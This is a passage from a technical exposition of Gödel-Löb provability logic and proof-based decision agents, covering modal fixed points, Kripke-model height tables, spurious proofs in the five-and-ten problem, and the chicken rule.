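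Proving that a fixed point exists takes more work, but one proof derives existence from uniqueness. *Lewis and Brouwer meet Strong Löb* (2024) credits it to Craig Smoryński, who in 1978 used Beth's definability theorem, by which some formula without p defines p whenever a set of conditions determines p's truth value. This proof doesn't give a practical way to find the fixed point. *Constructive Modalities with Provability Smack* (2017) shows that in a setting with distribution and internal necessitation, Löb's axiom holds if and only if every modalized formula has a fixed point. The direction from fixed points to Löb's axiom is familiar from the proof of Löb's theorem, which needed only Löb's three conditions and a solution of ψ ↔ (□ψ → P).

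### Why the unknown has to stay inside boxes

The equation p ↔ ¬p has no solution, since no sentence has the same truth value as its negation. The equation p ↔ p does not determine p, since every sentence solves it. These equations correspond to two programs that each run a copy of themselves, one returning the opposite of the copy's answer and the other returning the same answer. Neither program ever returns anything, because each copy first has to run another copy. A program that instead searches for a proof about its own output avoids this regress, because a proof can describe a program without running it.

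The diagonal lemma works for every formula F(x) of arithmetic, but it does not produce a solution of p ↔ ¬p. For that, F(x) would have to mean "x is the code of a false sentence", and by Tarski's theorem no formula of arithmetic means that. The theorem is proved by contradiction, since the diagonal lemma would turn such a formula into a solution of p ↔ ¬p.

Some equations that are not modalized still have solutions. *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics* (2014) reports Albert Visser's proof that GL has a fixed point whenever every unboxed occurrence of p is positive, which roughly means not negated. These solutions need not be unique. For example, both ⊥ and ¬□⊥ solve p ↔ (p ∧ ¬□⊥). If p means that a program presses a button, the program does not press it under the solution ⊥ but does under ¬□⊥, which is true because PA is consistent. The equation alone therefore does not determine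 whether the program presses the button.

### Possible worlds for provability

Kripke models make these equations easy to solve. A Kripke model consists of a set of "worlds", a relation that specifies which worlds each world "sees", and a truth value for each variable at each world. Ordinary connectives, such as "and" and "not", are evaluated separately at each world. The formula □P is true at a world if P is true at every world it sees.

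Models of GL must meet two further conditions. First, if u sees v and v sees w, then u sees w. Second, there is no infinite sequence of worlds in which each sees the next, so no world sees itself. Any path from world to world therefore ends at a world that sees nothing. At such a world □P is true for every P, even ⊥, because there is no world at which P could fail. So □P → P, which is not a principle of GL, fails there when P is ⊥.

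Löb's axiom, □(□A → A) → □A, is true at every world of such a model. Suppose □(□A → A) is true at w but □A is not. Then w sees worlds at which A is false. Since no path goes on forever, one of these worlds, v, sees no further world at which A is false. So □A is true at v. Since w sees v, □A → A is also true at v. Therefore A is true at v, which contradicts the choice of v as a world at which A is false.

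In 1971, before he knew of any connection between GL and arithmetic, Krister Segerberg proved the converse, that GL proves every formula that is true at all worlds of all these models. In fact, if GL does not prove a formula, the formula fails in some finite tree. Solovay later imitated these trees with sentences of arithmetic.

The worlds represent possibilities that PA cannot rule out, including false ones. At a dead end, □⊥, the statement that PA is inconsistent, is true. PA is in fact consistent, so it cannot refute □⊥.

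### One chain of heights

The *height* of a world is the number of steps in the longest path that starts from it. Dead ends have height 0. A world at height n sees only worlds of lower height, and it sees at least one at every lower height, namely those on its longest path. The truth value of a formula without variables therefore depends only on the height of the world, and we can calculate it on a single chain of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, with one rule for the box:

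□P is true at height n exactly if P is true at all heights below n.

So □⊥ is true only at height 0, and □□⊥ is true only at heights 0 and 1. In general, if □ⁿ stands for n boxes in a row, □ⁿ⊥ is true at the heights below n. The formula □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ ∧ ¬□ⁿ⊥ is true only at height n.

The same rule solves equations such as p ↔ ¬□p. At height 0 every boxed formula is true, so □p is true and p is false. At every greater height, □p is false because p is false at height 0, so p is true. The solution is therefore ¬□⊥, which is also false only at height 0.

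The values always settle. Once a formula fails at some height, its box is false at all greater heights, so a box can only change from true to false. If no box changes from one height to the next, p and all the other formulas also keep their values, so nothing changes at later heights either. At least one box must therefore become false at every step until the values settle. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* states that an equation with k boxes settles by height k at the latest.

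The settled value is also the truth about the numbers. Suppose a formula without variables is true from height k upward. Then ¬□ᵏ⊥ → A, where A is the formula, is true at every height, so GL proves it and PA proves the corresponding sentence. Since ¬□ᵏ⊥ is a true consistency axiom, A is true. If A is false from height k upward, the same argument shows that ¬A is true. For a sentence expressed by a formula without variables, this gives three tests:

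- PA proves the sentence if it is true at every height.
- PA+n proves it if it is true at every height from n upward.
- The sentence is true if it is true from some height upward.

The converse of each test also holds, so a sentence that is false at even one height has no proof in PA. No single height describes the actual numbers, because □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ is true at height n, while every sentence of this form is false for the actual numbers. A sentence's actual truth value is the one it settles on as the height increases.

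The tests yield a standard form for such sentences. Each one is eventually true or eventually false, so it is equivalent to a combination of ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on, with no more complicated nesting. Boolos (2010), in *On GL*, calls this normal form theorem one of the oldest results in provability logic.

Formulas with variables can require trees that branch. An example is

□((p ∧ □p) → q) ∨ □((q ∧ □q) → p).

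It is true at every world of every chain, but GL does not prove it, because it is false at a world that sees just two dead ends, one where only p is true and one where only q is true. Checking chains is again enough if every variable stands for a sentence built from □⊥ with boxes and connectives. Saitou and Noguchi (2026) checked this result by computer in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*. When p is the only variable, the solutions of the equations considered here are all sentences of this kind.

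### Four programs

Suppose a program decides whether to press a button by looking for a proof in PA, and let p be the sentence that it presses the button. The program can look for a proof of p or of ¬p, and it can press the button if there is a proof or if there is none, which gives four equations.

| Equation | Height 0 | Height 1 | Height 2 and above | Solution | Does it press? | What PA proves |
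|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p ↔ □p | true | true | true | ⊤ | yes | p |
| p ↔ ¬□p | false | true | true | ¬□⊥ | yes | neither p nor ¬p |
| p ↔ □¬p | true | false | false | □⊥ | no | neither p nor ¬p |
| p ↔ ¬□¬p | false | false | false | ⊥ | no | ¬p |

Let p mean that a program presses a button. If p ↔ □p, the program presses if it can prove that it will. This is Henkin's equation, and the program does press. If p ↔ ¬□¬p, the program presses unless it can prove that it will not. This second program never presses, which may be surprising because it needs a proof to refrain, while the first needs a proof to act. In both cases there is a proof of what the program will do, and the program does it because of that proof.

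With p ↔ ¬□p, the program presses unless it can prove that it will. This is Gödel's equation, so PA does not prove p, and the program presses. With p ↔ □¬p, the program presses only if it can prove that it will not. This is the agent with the reversed chocolate offer, and it does not press. PA cannot prove what the program does in either case, but PA+1 can, because the values in the table are constant from height 1 upward. The program with p ↔ ¬□p needs a halting oracle because it has to act when no proof exists.

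Replacing p with ¬p and negating both sides turns p ↔ □p into p ↔ ¬□¬p, and p ↔ ¬□p into p ↔ □¬p. The solutions to the two equations in each pair are therefore negations of each other.

### Equations with other variables

If an equation contains variables other than p, one can no longer read the solution off a single chain. Arbital describes a method that works in general. Suppose first that p occurs inside only one box, so that φ(p) has the form B(□D(p)), where B is the part outside the box. Replace the box with ⊤, which gives B(⊤), and then put this formula in place of p in the original:

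H = B(□D(B(⊤))).

For example, let the equation be p ↔ ¬□(q → p). Replacing □(q → p) with ⊤ gives ¬⊤, which is ⊥. Substituting ⊥ for p in ¬□(q → p) then gives the solution ¬□(q → ⊥), or ¬□¬q. The formula □(q → p) means that PA with the additional axiom q (PA+q) proves p, so p is a Gödel sentence for PA+q. The solution ¬□¬q means that PA+q is consistent.

To see why the method works, take a finite tree and assign p the truth values that the equation requires, starting from the dead ends. If □D(p) is true at a world w, it is also true at every world w sees, so p has the same value as B(⊤) at w and at all of those worlds. Therefore □D(B(⊤)) is true at w too. Conversely, suppose □D(B(⊤)) is true at w but □D(p) is not. Then w sees a world v where D(p) is false but which sees no other such world. Since □D(p) is true at v, p has the same value as B(⊤) at v and at every world v sees. Then D(B(⊤))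 is also false at v, which contradicts the truth of □D(B(⊤)) at w. The two boxed formulas therefore always have the same value, and replacing □D(p) with □D(B(⊤)) turns B(□D(p)) into H.

If p occurs inside several boxes, one solves a simpler equation for each box, formed by replacing that box and its contents with ⊤. The solution then replaces p inside that box in the original equation.

The method also shows why defining "acceptable" as "safe, or provably acceptable" fails. With s for "safe" and p for "acceptable", the equation is p ↔ (s ∨ □p). Replacing □p with ⊤ turns the right side into ⊤. Putting that ⊤ back in for p gives the solution s ∨ □⊤, which is also ⊤, so everything counts as acceptable whether or not it is safe.

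### Several equations at once

Programs that reason about each other lead to several equations with several unknowns. If every unknown occurs only inside boxes, there is again exactly one solution. We can solve the first equation for its unknown while treating the others as ordinary variables, substitute the result into the remaining equations, and repeat until no unknowns are left. If the equations have no variables besides the unknowns, it is easier to fill in one table for all the equations together.

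Suppose the first of two programs presses its button if PA proves that the second will press, and the second presses unless PA proves that the first will. Let p mean that the first program presses and q mean that the second does. The equations are then p ↔ □q and q ↔ ¬□p.

| | Height 0 | Height 1 | Height 2 | Height 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □q | true | false | false | false |
| □p | true | true | false | false |
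| p | true | false | false | false |
| q | false | false | true | true |

The solutions are □⊥ for p and ¬□□⊥ for q. The first program does not press and the second does. Since there are two boxes, the values must settle by height 2, and they do not settle earlier. Predicting the second program requires PA+2, because q is false at height 1 and PA+1 therefore does not prove it.

An unknown can also appear outside a box if substitution removes the unboxed occurrence. In the reversed chocolate offer, U ↔ ¬A leaves A unboxed, but substituting ¬A for U in the agent's rule gives a modalized equation. If substitution instead leads to something like p ↔ ¬p, the system doesn't describe any program.

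### How hard the calculation is

GL is decidable because, for any formula, one only has to search trees up to a certain size for a counterexample. But the decision problem is *PSPACE-complete*, which means that a computer can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory and that every other problem solvable this way reduces to it. A fast method for deciding all formulas of GL would therefore give a fast method for all these problems, which many complexity theorists believe is impossible.

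According to *On the complexity of the closed fragment of Japaridze's provability logic* (2013), GL remains PSPACE-complete even for formulas with a single variable, while formulas without variables take only polynomial time. This drop does not happen in every modal logic. *The closed fragment of IL is PSPACE hard* (2020) points out that the basic modal logic K, which has distribution and necessitation but not Löb's axiom, is PSPACE-complete even without variables. Formulas without variables can distinguish worlds by how they branch in K, but only by their height in GL.

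The table method shows why these cases are easy. A formula with k boxes needs at most k + 1 columns and one row for each of its parts, and each entry depends on only a few others. The same is true of a system of modalized equations whose only letters are the ones it defines. *A primer on provability logic* leaves open whether PSPACE-completeness would be a problem in practice and guesses that the formulas of interest might be short enough for it not to matter. For agents that such systems describe, length is not a serious worry, since the work grows only polynomially. Barasz and colleagues used a program based on Kripke models to check the results of their examples.

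### Machine-checked proofs

Several groups have verified the theory of GL with proof assistants, programs that accept a proof only if every step follows from the rules of a formal system. In *Mechanising Gödel-Löb provability logic in HOL Light*, Maggesi and Perini Brogi (2022) use the proof assistant HOL Light to prove that GL's theorems are exactly the formulas true in all finite models of the kind described above. They also built an automatic prover that, given a formula, either produces a formal theorem stating that GL proves it or gives the information needed to construct a model in which it fails. The prover searches for a proof while keeping track of which worlds see which. Searching all models up to the size that the completeness proof allows would also be a decision procedure, but it might need exponential memory. *Growing a Modular Framework for Modal Systems* (Bilotta, 2025) presents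 a more general HOL Light library that covers GL, K and two other modal logics.

These HOL Light results concern GL as a modal logic and leave its connection to arithmetic to ordinary mathematical proofs. Saitou and Noguchi have now verified that connection in the proof assistant Lean. Their library contains Gödel's incompleteness theorems, Löb's theorem, the fixed point theorem with uniqueness, and Solovay's theorem for PA. They completed the proof of Solovay's theorem in April 2025 without AI-generated code, and they know of no earlier machine-checked proof of it. For later work, including a classification of the logics that can describe one theory's provability from the standpoint of another, they wrote the formal statements and chose the strategy, then used Anthropic's model Claude to write most of the detailed proofs. This took about three weeks.

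Saitou and Noguchi recount that researchers have already found and repaired a mistake in the published proof of a theorem about GL and related logics while formalizing it in the proof assistant Rocq. The Lean library is not yet convenient for solving particular equations. Its proof of the fixed point theorem provides a way to compute the solution, but someone must first enter a complete formal derivation by hand. The HOL Light prover is easier to use because one can calculate a solution H with a table and then use the prover to confirm H ↔ φ(H).

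## Choosing an action by searching for proofs

Slepnev and Nesov's agent chooses by proving theorems about its own payoffs. For each possible action a, it looks for a number u such that PA proves A() = a → U() = u. Once it has such a theorem for every action, it takes the action with the highest u. Since PA is sound, the theorem about the chosen action is true, and the agent receives the payoff it expected. There is no similar guarantee for the payoffs in the other theorems, because their "if" parts are false.

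An agent with a halting oracle goes through the possible payoffs for an action one at a time, asks the oracle whether PA proves the conditional, records the first payoff that gets a "yes", and moves on to the next action. The order of the questions matters only if PA proves two different payoffs for the same action. In that case, PA proves that the agent doesn't take the action and therefore proves every payoff for it, so the agent records whichever payoff it asked about first.

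### The five-and-ten problem

A $5 bill and a $10 bill lie on a table, and the agent may take one of them. U() returns 5 if A() returns 5, and 10 if A() returns 10. The agent can end up with $5 even though there is no predictor or opponent and the code of U() shows what each bill is worth.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, sets out the derivation. Suppose the agent's first question about the $5 bill is whether it pays 5, and its first question about the $10 bill is whether it pays 0. PA then proves each of these lines:

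```
1.  A() = 5 → U() = 5                        from the code of U
2.  □(A() = 5 → U() = 5)                     necessitation, from 1
3.  the agent records 5 for the $5 bill      from 2 (*)
4.  □(A() = 5) → □(A() ≠ 10)                 it takes only one bill
5.  □(A() = 5) → □(A() = 10 → U() = 0)       from 4
6.  □(A() = 5) → the agent records 0
                 for the $10 bill            from 5 (*)
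7.  □(A() = 5) → A() = 5                     from 3 and 6
8.  A() = 5                                  Löb's theorem, from 7
```

Lines 1 to 3 establish that the $5 bill is worth $5 and that the agent finds this out. Line 4 starts from the supposition that PA proves the agent takes $5. PA would then also prove that the agent does not take $10. By line 5, PA would therefore prove that taking $10 would pay nothing, since a conditional with a false "if" part is always true. The agent would record that payoff by line 6, then compare 5 with 0 and take the $5 by line 7. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that the agent takes $5 without needing the supposition.

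So PA proves that the agent takes $5, and because PA is sound, the agent does take $5. Every line of the argument is true, including the theorem that if the agent takes $10, it gets 0. A proof of such a theorem is called a *spurious proof* when it holds only because the agent provably does not take the action in question. Here the spurious proof leads the agent to leave the $10, which is why the proof exists.

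The two starred lines go from "there is a proof" to "the agent records this payoff", which requires PA to prove facts about the agent's search order. Line 6 is the more delicate one because there is also a proof that the $10 bill pays 10, and an agent that checked 10 before 0 would record 10. If the starred steps were always available, the same derivation with the bills swapped would prove A() = 10, and PA would be inconsistent. Benson-Tilsen therefore regards knowledge of one's own search order as a dangerous kind of self-knowledge.

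*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, applies Löb's theorem to the sentence "if the agent takes $5 it gets 5, and if it takes $10 it gets 0". An agent that finds a proof of this sentence takes the $5, which makes both halves true. The agent would not learn of its mistake from experience, because it never takes the $10 and so never sees the result.

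The same failure can occur in Newcomb's problem. PA proves the sensible payoffs for one-boxing and two-boxing, but Nesov (2012) points out in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* that the agent won't necessarily act on them. If its search found "A() = 1 → U() = 0" and "A() = 2 → U() = 1000" first, it would two-box, which would make both statements true.

### Proof searches that mislead

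Benja Fallenstein first noticed that spurious proofs can mislead agents of this kind. Slepnev then built a program that is misled by one, in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). The payoff is 5 for action 1 and 10 for any other action. A separate program, Q, searches for proofs and passes one to the agent. If the agent receives a valid proof that some action leads to a payoff u and that every other action leads to at most u, it takes that action. Otherwise it decides by its own methods.

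Q looks for a proof of one sentence, X: "action 1 leads to 5, and any other action leads to at most 5". If PA proves X, then Q finds a proof, the agent checks it and takes action 1, and X is true. The first half of X is true because action 1 leads to 5, and the second half is vacuously true because the agent takes no other action. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X. Q therefore finds a proof, and the agent takes action 1. Checking the proof doesn't protect the agent, because the proof is valid.

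Q returns only valid proofs, though it may look like sabotage. Nesov observed in a comment on the example that Q differs from an ordinary proof search only in ignoring the natural proofs. One could also build something like Q by accident. Suppose the world program runs a long calculation before it returns 10. A natural proof that action 2 is best has to follow that calculation. The spurious proof for action 1 can skip it, since it doesn't matter what the world program would do after an action the agent doesn't take. A search that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs could then reach the spurious proof first. *Embedded Agency* also warns that spurious proofs can be short and hardly get longer as the world becomes harder to predict.

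If the long calculation ended in 0 instead of 10, action 1 would be best, but the same search could still choose it for the same bad reason. Testing the agent on problems of this kind would not reveal the fault.

### What the search order decides

Benson-Tilsen fully determines how much damage the search order can do for a simple class of agents. The agent has finitely many actions, its payoff depends only on which one it takes, and PA can prove the payoff of each. For each action, the agent has a list of possible payoffs and asks the oracle about them in order, as described above. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff, breaking ties in favor of the one that comes last in its list of actions.

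An action's *true payoff* is the payoff it really brings, and its *first payoff* is the one the agent asks about first. The agent always records one of these two, so the rest of the list doesn't matter. PA proves the conditional with the true payoff. If the agent records a different payoff, PA proves two different payoffs for the action and therefore every payoff, including the first, so the first is the one the agent records.

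Two definitions state the result:

- One action *dominates* another if its true payoff and its first payoff are both higher than the other action's first payoff.
- An action is *safe* if it dominates every action with a higher true payoff and no action with a lower true payoff dominates it.

Benson-Tilsen's theorem is that exactly one action is safe and the agent takes it. (Equal payoffs count as higher for the action that wins ties.)

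The proof uses Löb's theorem again. Suppose the agent takes action a, but some action b with a lower true payoff dominates a. Assume □(A() ≠ a) in PA. The agent then records a's first payoff for a. For b, it records either b's true payoff or b's first payoff, and both are higher than a's first payoff, so it does not take a. PA therefore proves □(A() ≠ a) → A() ≠ a, and by Löb's theorem it proves A() ≠ a. But the agent does take a, and PA proves nothing false, so this is a contradiction. A similar argument excludes the case where b has a higher true payoff and a fails to dominate it. So the agent's action is safe. No other action can be safe, because the one with the lower true payoff would have to dominate the other, and a safe action is never dominated by an action that pays less.

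In the five-and-ten problem, the true payoffs are 5 for taking the $5 bill and 10 for taking the $10 bill. The $10 bill is safe unless the $5 bill dominates it. Suppose the possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10, and the agent breaks ties by taking the $10 bill.

| First payoff for $5 | First payoff for $10 | Does $5 dominate $10? | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | yes, since 5 (true) and 5 (first) both exceed 0 | $5 |
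| 0 | 0 | no, since its first payoff does not exceed 0 | $10 |
| 0 | 5 | no, since its first payoff does not exceed 5 | $10 |
| 10 | 10 | no, since its true payoff does not exceed 10 | $10 |

The top row uses the same order as the derivation. When both searches start at a payoff of 0, the choice depends on how the agent breaks ties. If ties went to the $5 bill, it would dominate the $10 bill and the agent would take it. When the search for the $5 bill starts at 0 and the search for the $10 bill starts at 5, the agent takes the $10 bill for a bad reason, which is that PA proves it does not take the $5 bill. If the bills were swapped, so that the first search started at 0 for the $10 bill and the second at 5 for the $5 bill, the $5 bill would dominate and the agent would take it.

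Only the order in the bottom row works however one arranges the payoffs. Benson-Tilsen concludes that an agent that knows nothing about the problem beyond the lists of actions and possible payoffs can guarantee itself the best payoff only by starting every search at the highest possible payoff, or at a symbol that counts as higher than any number. Suppose instead that the search for some action b starts lower than the rest. Another action that pays more than this starting point dominates b, and the agent will not take b even if b pays more still. (With finitely many payoffs there is one harmless exception. The search for the action that wins all ties can start at the second-highest payoff while the others start at the highest, because an action then dominates it only by paying the maximum.)

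Starting the search at the highest payoff works because spurious proofs then make an action more attractive to the agent. Suppose the agent starts every search at ∞, which no action pays. If PA proved that the agent does not take some action, the agent would record ∞ for that action, and would then choose an action for which it had recorded ∞. It would receive a finite payoff from an action that PA had proved pays ∞. Since PA is sound, this never happens, so PA does not rule out any action and the agent records only true payoffs.

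### The chicken rule

Nesov had already found a more direct way to get the same protection. Before it looks for payoffs, the agent checks whether PA proves A() ≠ a for some action a. If so, it takes that action at once. This would make the theorem false, so if PA is sound, it proves no such theorem. Nesov's early formulation, quoted in the discussion of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, was "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". The rule is usually called "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses.

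Slepnev's complete agent has three steps:

```
1.  If PA proves A() ≠ a for some action a, return a.
2.  For each action a, find a payoff u such that PA proves
    A() = a → U() = u. If some action has none, give up.
3.  Return the action with the highest payoff found.
```

In Newcomb's problem, PA proves that one-boxing pays 1000000 and two-boxing pays 1000, so step 2 can find a payoff for each action. If PA also proved a different payoff for either action, it would prove that the agent does not take that action. Step 1 would then make the agent take it, so PA would have proved something false, which is impossible because PA is sound. The agent therefore compares 1000000 with 1000 and one-boxes.

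Only the calculation of the two payoffs in this argument is specific to Newcomb's problem. The same proof shows that the agent takes the $10 in the five-and-ten problem, whatever order it searches in. The argument requires PA to be sound, so PA cannot prove that the agent one-boxes, although a stronger system such as ZF can.

Because PA never proves A() ≠ a, the consequences of each action stay consistent, even for actions the agent does not take. Nesov later compared the rule with the standard proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops. In that proof, a program runs the supposed predictor on itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts. Similarly, the agent would take any action that PA proved it would not take.

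Deliberately contradicting a proof about oneself works better than responses that may seem more sensible, such as obeying it. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) explains that if an agent obeys such proofs, Löb's theorem lets someone prove that it will take an arbitrary action, whether an adversary supplies the proof or the agent finds it. For example, an agent that first checks for a proof that it takes $5, and obeys any it finds, satisfies □(A() = 5) → A() = 5 by design, so by Löb's theorem it takes the $5.

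Another response is to skip any action that PA rules out and choose the best of the rest. A commenter suggested this to Slepnev, and Nesov replied that it amounts to fatalism, since an agent that can prove it will take some action then takes it without comparing it with anything. The method of heights confirms this. At height 0 every boxed sentence is true, so every action counts as ruled out, and the agent takes the action d that its code prescribes when no action remains. At height 1, PA rules out everything except d, so the agent takes d again. The same happens at every later height, so the agent always takes d, whatever the payoffs.

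A third variant, in *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, avoids the rule by looking for lower bounds, theorems of the form A() = a → U() ≥ u. The agent searches for a limited time and takes the action with the highest bound it has proved. By soundness, it receives at least that much. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that searches long enough proves a bound of 1000000 for one-boxing, and only one-boxing pays that much, so it one-boxes. As with a search that starts at the top, a spurious proof of a high payoff would lead the agent to take the action, so no such proof exists.

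### An agent that is a formula

Programs and oracles are not essential. Nisan Stiennon (2012), in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, defines the agent as a formula of arithmetic, using the diagonal lemma to let the formula refer to itself. No program can compute what the agent does, but PA can state it. The agent has two moves, C and D, and follows these clauses in order:

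1. If PA proves that it plays C, it plays D.
2. If PA proves that it plays D, it plays C.
3. If there are payoffs a > b such that PA proves that C leads to a and D leads to b, it plays C.
4. Otherwise it plays D.

The first two clauses are the chicken rule for two moves. Stiennon proves that they apply only if PA or PA+1 is inconsistent. In terms of heights, clause 1 applies at height 0, and the agent plays D. At height 1, "the agent plays D" is true at all lower heights, so clause 2 applies and the agent plays C. From height 2 upward, neither "the agent plays C" nor "the agent plays D" is true at all lower heights, so the agent decides by clauses 3 and 4. Since PA+1 is consistent, the agent also uses clauses 3 and 4 in reality.

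Suppose C always pays 5 and D always pays 10. If PA had a spurious proof that C pays more, its conclusion would have to hold at every height. But the chicken clauses ensure that each move occurs somewhere on the chain. The agent plays C at height 1 and gets 5, and it plays D at height 0 and gets 10. PA therefore proves no other payoff for either move, so clause 3 fails and the agent plays D. If the payoffs are swapped, clause 3 applies and the agent plays C.

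Stiennon also lets the agent play a Prisoner's Dilemma against itself. Each player gets 1 if both play C and 0 if both play D. If only one plays D, that player gets 2 and the other gets −1. The players use the same formula, but each fills in its own position in the game, so PA has to prove that their moves agree. We can check this by going up the chain. Both play D at height 0 and C at height 1. At any later height, if the players agree at all lower heights, PA "proves" for each of them that C leads to 1 and D leads to 0, so both play C. They therefore agree at every height, and they cooperate.

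The formula makes D the default move, which an agent plays when it has no proof that C is better. Stiennon therefore checked what happens if the moves swap roles, so that mutual D yields 1 and mutual C yields 0. The agents still cooperate, now by playing D. This was only a conjecture at first, because a proof had to show that the agent would find no spurious reason to play C, but Stiennon later proved it.

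### What the rule costs

The chicken rule keeps an agent from knowing what it will do. Benson-Tilsen finds this unappealing because the agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its self-knowledge. The theorem about search orders partly justifies the rule by showing that agents of this class cannot guarantee the best payoff in any substantially different way.

The loss is also smaller than it sounds, because PA can still prove what follows from each action, even though it cannot prove which action the agent takes. Nesov gives the example of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent needs to know that if it cooperates, the other player will too, but does not need to know whether it will cooperate. The rule leaves conditionals like this provable. Knowing them seems to be about as much as a person needs in deliberation, since someone who already knew the outcome would have nothing left to decide.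 An observer who assumes that PA is sound can still predict what the agent will do.

Benson-Tilsen also asks whether an agent that could edit its own code would delete the rule. Deleting it can make spurious proofs possible again, because the rule affects what PA can prove about the agent even though the agent never acts on it.

An agent that judges its possible successors by what PA proves about them might still delete the rule. Suppose it must choose between two successors for the five-and-ten problem. One follows the chicken rule, and the other has no such rule and starts with payoffs of 0 for the $5 bill and 5 for the $10 bill, as in the third row of the table. PA proves that the candidate without the rule takes the $10. It does not prove this of the candidate with the rule, which takes the $5 at height 0 or 1, depending on which bill it checks first. Both candidates in fact take the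 $10, but a parent that requires a proof in PA chooses the one without the rule. That successor would take the $5 if the bills were swapped. A parent that reasons in PA+2 avoids this problem because it can prove that both candidates take the $10. The objection is therefore partly a case of the Löbian obstacle, in which an agent cannot verify that a good successor is good. The 2025 results of Demski and colleagues on agents that do not want to modify themselves don't settle the objection, because those agents compare expected payoffs instead of looking for proofs.

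Another objection is that the rule checks only for proofs about the agent's choice, when proofs about other facts can cause the same problem. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that always pictures a number just before choosing it. One might prove from scans of the agent's brain that it will picture a 5, without first proving that it will take the $5. One can also prove that if it takes the $10, it pictures a 10. Supposing that it takes the $10 then leads to a contradiction, from which any payoff follows. A perfect predictor's forecast could play the same role as the mental picture.

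For an agent with an oracle, this complaint is mistaken. If PA proves that the agent pictures only a 5, and that taking the $10 would mean picturing a 10, then PA also proves that the agent does not take the $10. The rule applies if such a proof exists, even if no one has written it down, so the agent would take the $10 and the scans would have been wrong. The complaint is stronger against an agent whose search stops before it has combined the two facts. Nesov deals with that case by having the agent look for proofs about its own choice that are a little more than twice as long as the natural proofs about payoffs. If a spurious payoff and a natural one both have proofs within the shorter limit, those proofs combine into a proof that triggers the rule.

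The same essay makes a stronger objection when it calls the rule a "hack" that avoids one contradiction without explaining how to construct counterfactuals. The rule ensures that PA does not refute A() = a, but it does not ensure that adding A() = a as an axiom gives a theory that correctly describes what would happen if the agent took a. The rule also protects an agent only when it reasons about itself. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always returns Low, in a world that pays 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low. Suppose a search for the program's best action starts from the highest payoff and tries Med before High. It recommends Med, because PA proves that the program never returns Med and therefore that Med would pay 3. The program has no chicken rule to prevent this, and the search cannot detect that the proof is spurious.

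The rule also doesn't carry over easily to agents that reason with probabilities. The obvious counterpart is to take any action that has probability zero. In the framework for assigning probabilities to sentences that Benson-Tilsen considers, this may raise the action's probability only to an infinitesimal, a quantity smaller than every positive real number. Ordinary uncertainty doesn't solve the problem either. According to *Embedded Agency*, an agent that is 95% sure it faces a five-and-ten problem can still go wrong in the usual way within that 95%.

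Another proposal is to have the agent very occasionally act at random, so that no action is impossible. In the discussion of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev objected that this only works if all copies of the agent randomize together. If the two calls to A() in Newcomb's problem randomize independently, two-boxing at random gives the agent no information about the prediction, and taking both boxes looks better by $1,000, as in causal decision theory. If they share one source of randomness, the agent one-boxes, but whoever writes the problem must mark every place in the world where the agent's decision appears, which the search for proofs was meant to make unnecessary.

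## The decision procedure written as modal formulas

The agents described so far act only on whether certain sentences are provable, which GL can express. Slepnev's *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (2014) therefore defines a decision-making agent directly by formulas of GL. Benja Fallenstein's *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2014) explains how to get such formulas from a program with a halting oracle. Once we have the formulas, a table of heights shows what the agent does.

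### From a program to an equation

Fallenstein's example is a world that pays 10 if the agent takes action 1 and 5 if it takes action 2. The agent looks for an action that provably leads to 10:

```
def A():
    if Provable("A() = 1 → U() = 10"): return 1
    if Provable("A() = 2 → U() = 10"): return 2
    return 2
```

Let a be the sentence "A() = 1" and u the sentence "U() = 10". Both are sentences of arithmetic even though A() uses an oracle, because arithmetic can define what such a program returns much as it does for an ordinary program. From the code of U(), PA proves u ↔ a. From the code of A(), it proves a ↔ □(a → u), since the agent takes action 1 exactly when its first search succeeds. (The second search makes no difference, because the agent returns 2 whether or not that search succeeds.) Substituting a for u gives a ↔ □(a → a). The right side is provable, so PA proves that the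 agent takes action 1.

The code matters only for establishing the two equivalences. Because fixed points are unique, the equivalences alone determine what the agent does.

Slepnev's slides compare building these agents as sentences of arithmetic, as programs with a provability oracle, and as formulas of GL. The three approaches are equivalent, but GL has the advantage of being decidable.

### Problems and theories as lists of formulas

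With more actions and outcomes, we let aᵢ mean that the agent takes action i and uⱼ mean that the j-th best outcome occurs. Outcomes that are equally good share a letter. The agent takes exactly one action, and exactly one outcome occurs.

A *modal decision problem* is a list of formulas P₁, …, Pₙ in the action letters, where Pⱼ states the condition for outcome j. Newcomb's problem has four conceivable payoffs. If a₁ means one-boxing and a₂ two-boxing, its formulas are

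```
u₁ ($1,001,000)  ↔  a₂ ∧ a₁
u₂ ($1,000,000)  ↔  a₁ ∧ a₁
u₃ ($1,000)      ↔  a₂ ∧ ¬a₁
u₄ ($0)          ↔  a₁ ∧ ¬a₁
```

In each line, the first letter after the arrow describes the agent's choice and the rest describes the prediction. Since the agent cannot take both actions, the right sides simplify to ⊥, a₁, a₂ and ⊥. If the predictor searched for a proof of one-boxing instead of running the agent, □a₁ would replace a₁ in the second position. A decision problem may contain both boxed and unboxed action letters.

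Nesov's variant, in which the predictor runs a different program that always returns the same output as A(), needs no special treatment. If PA proves that the outputs agree, the same letter can stand for both. In the discussion of Slepnev's article, Abram Demski counts this as a merit of the approach, because nobody has to locate the agent within the world.

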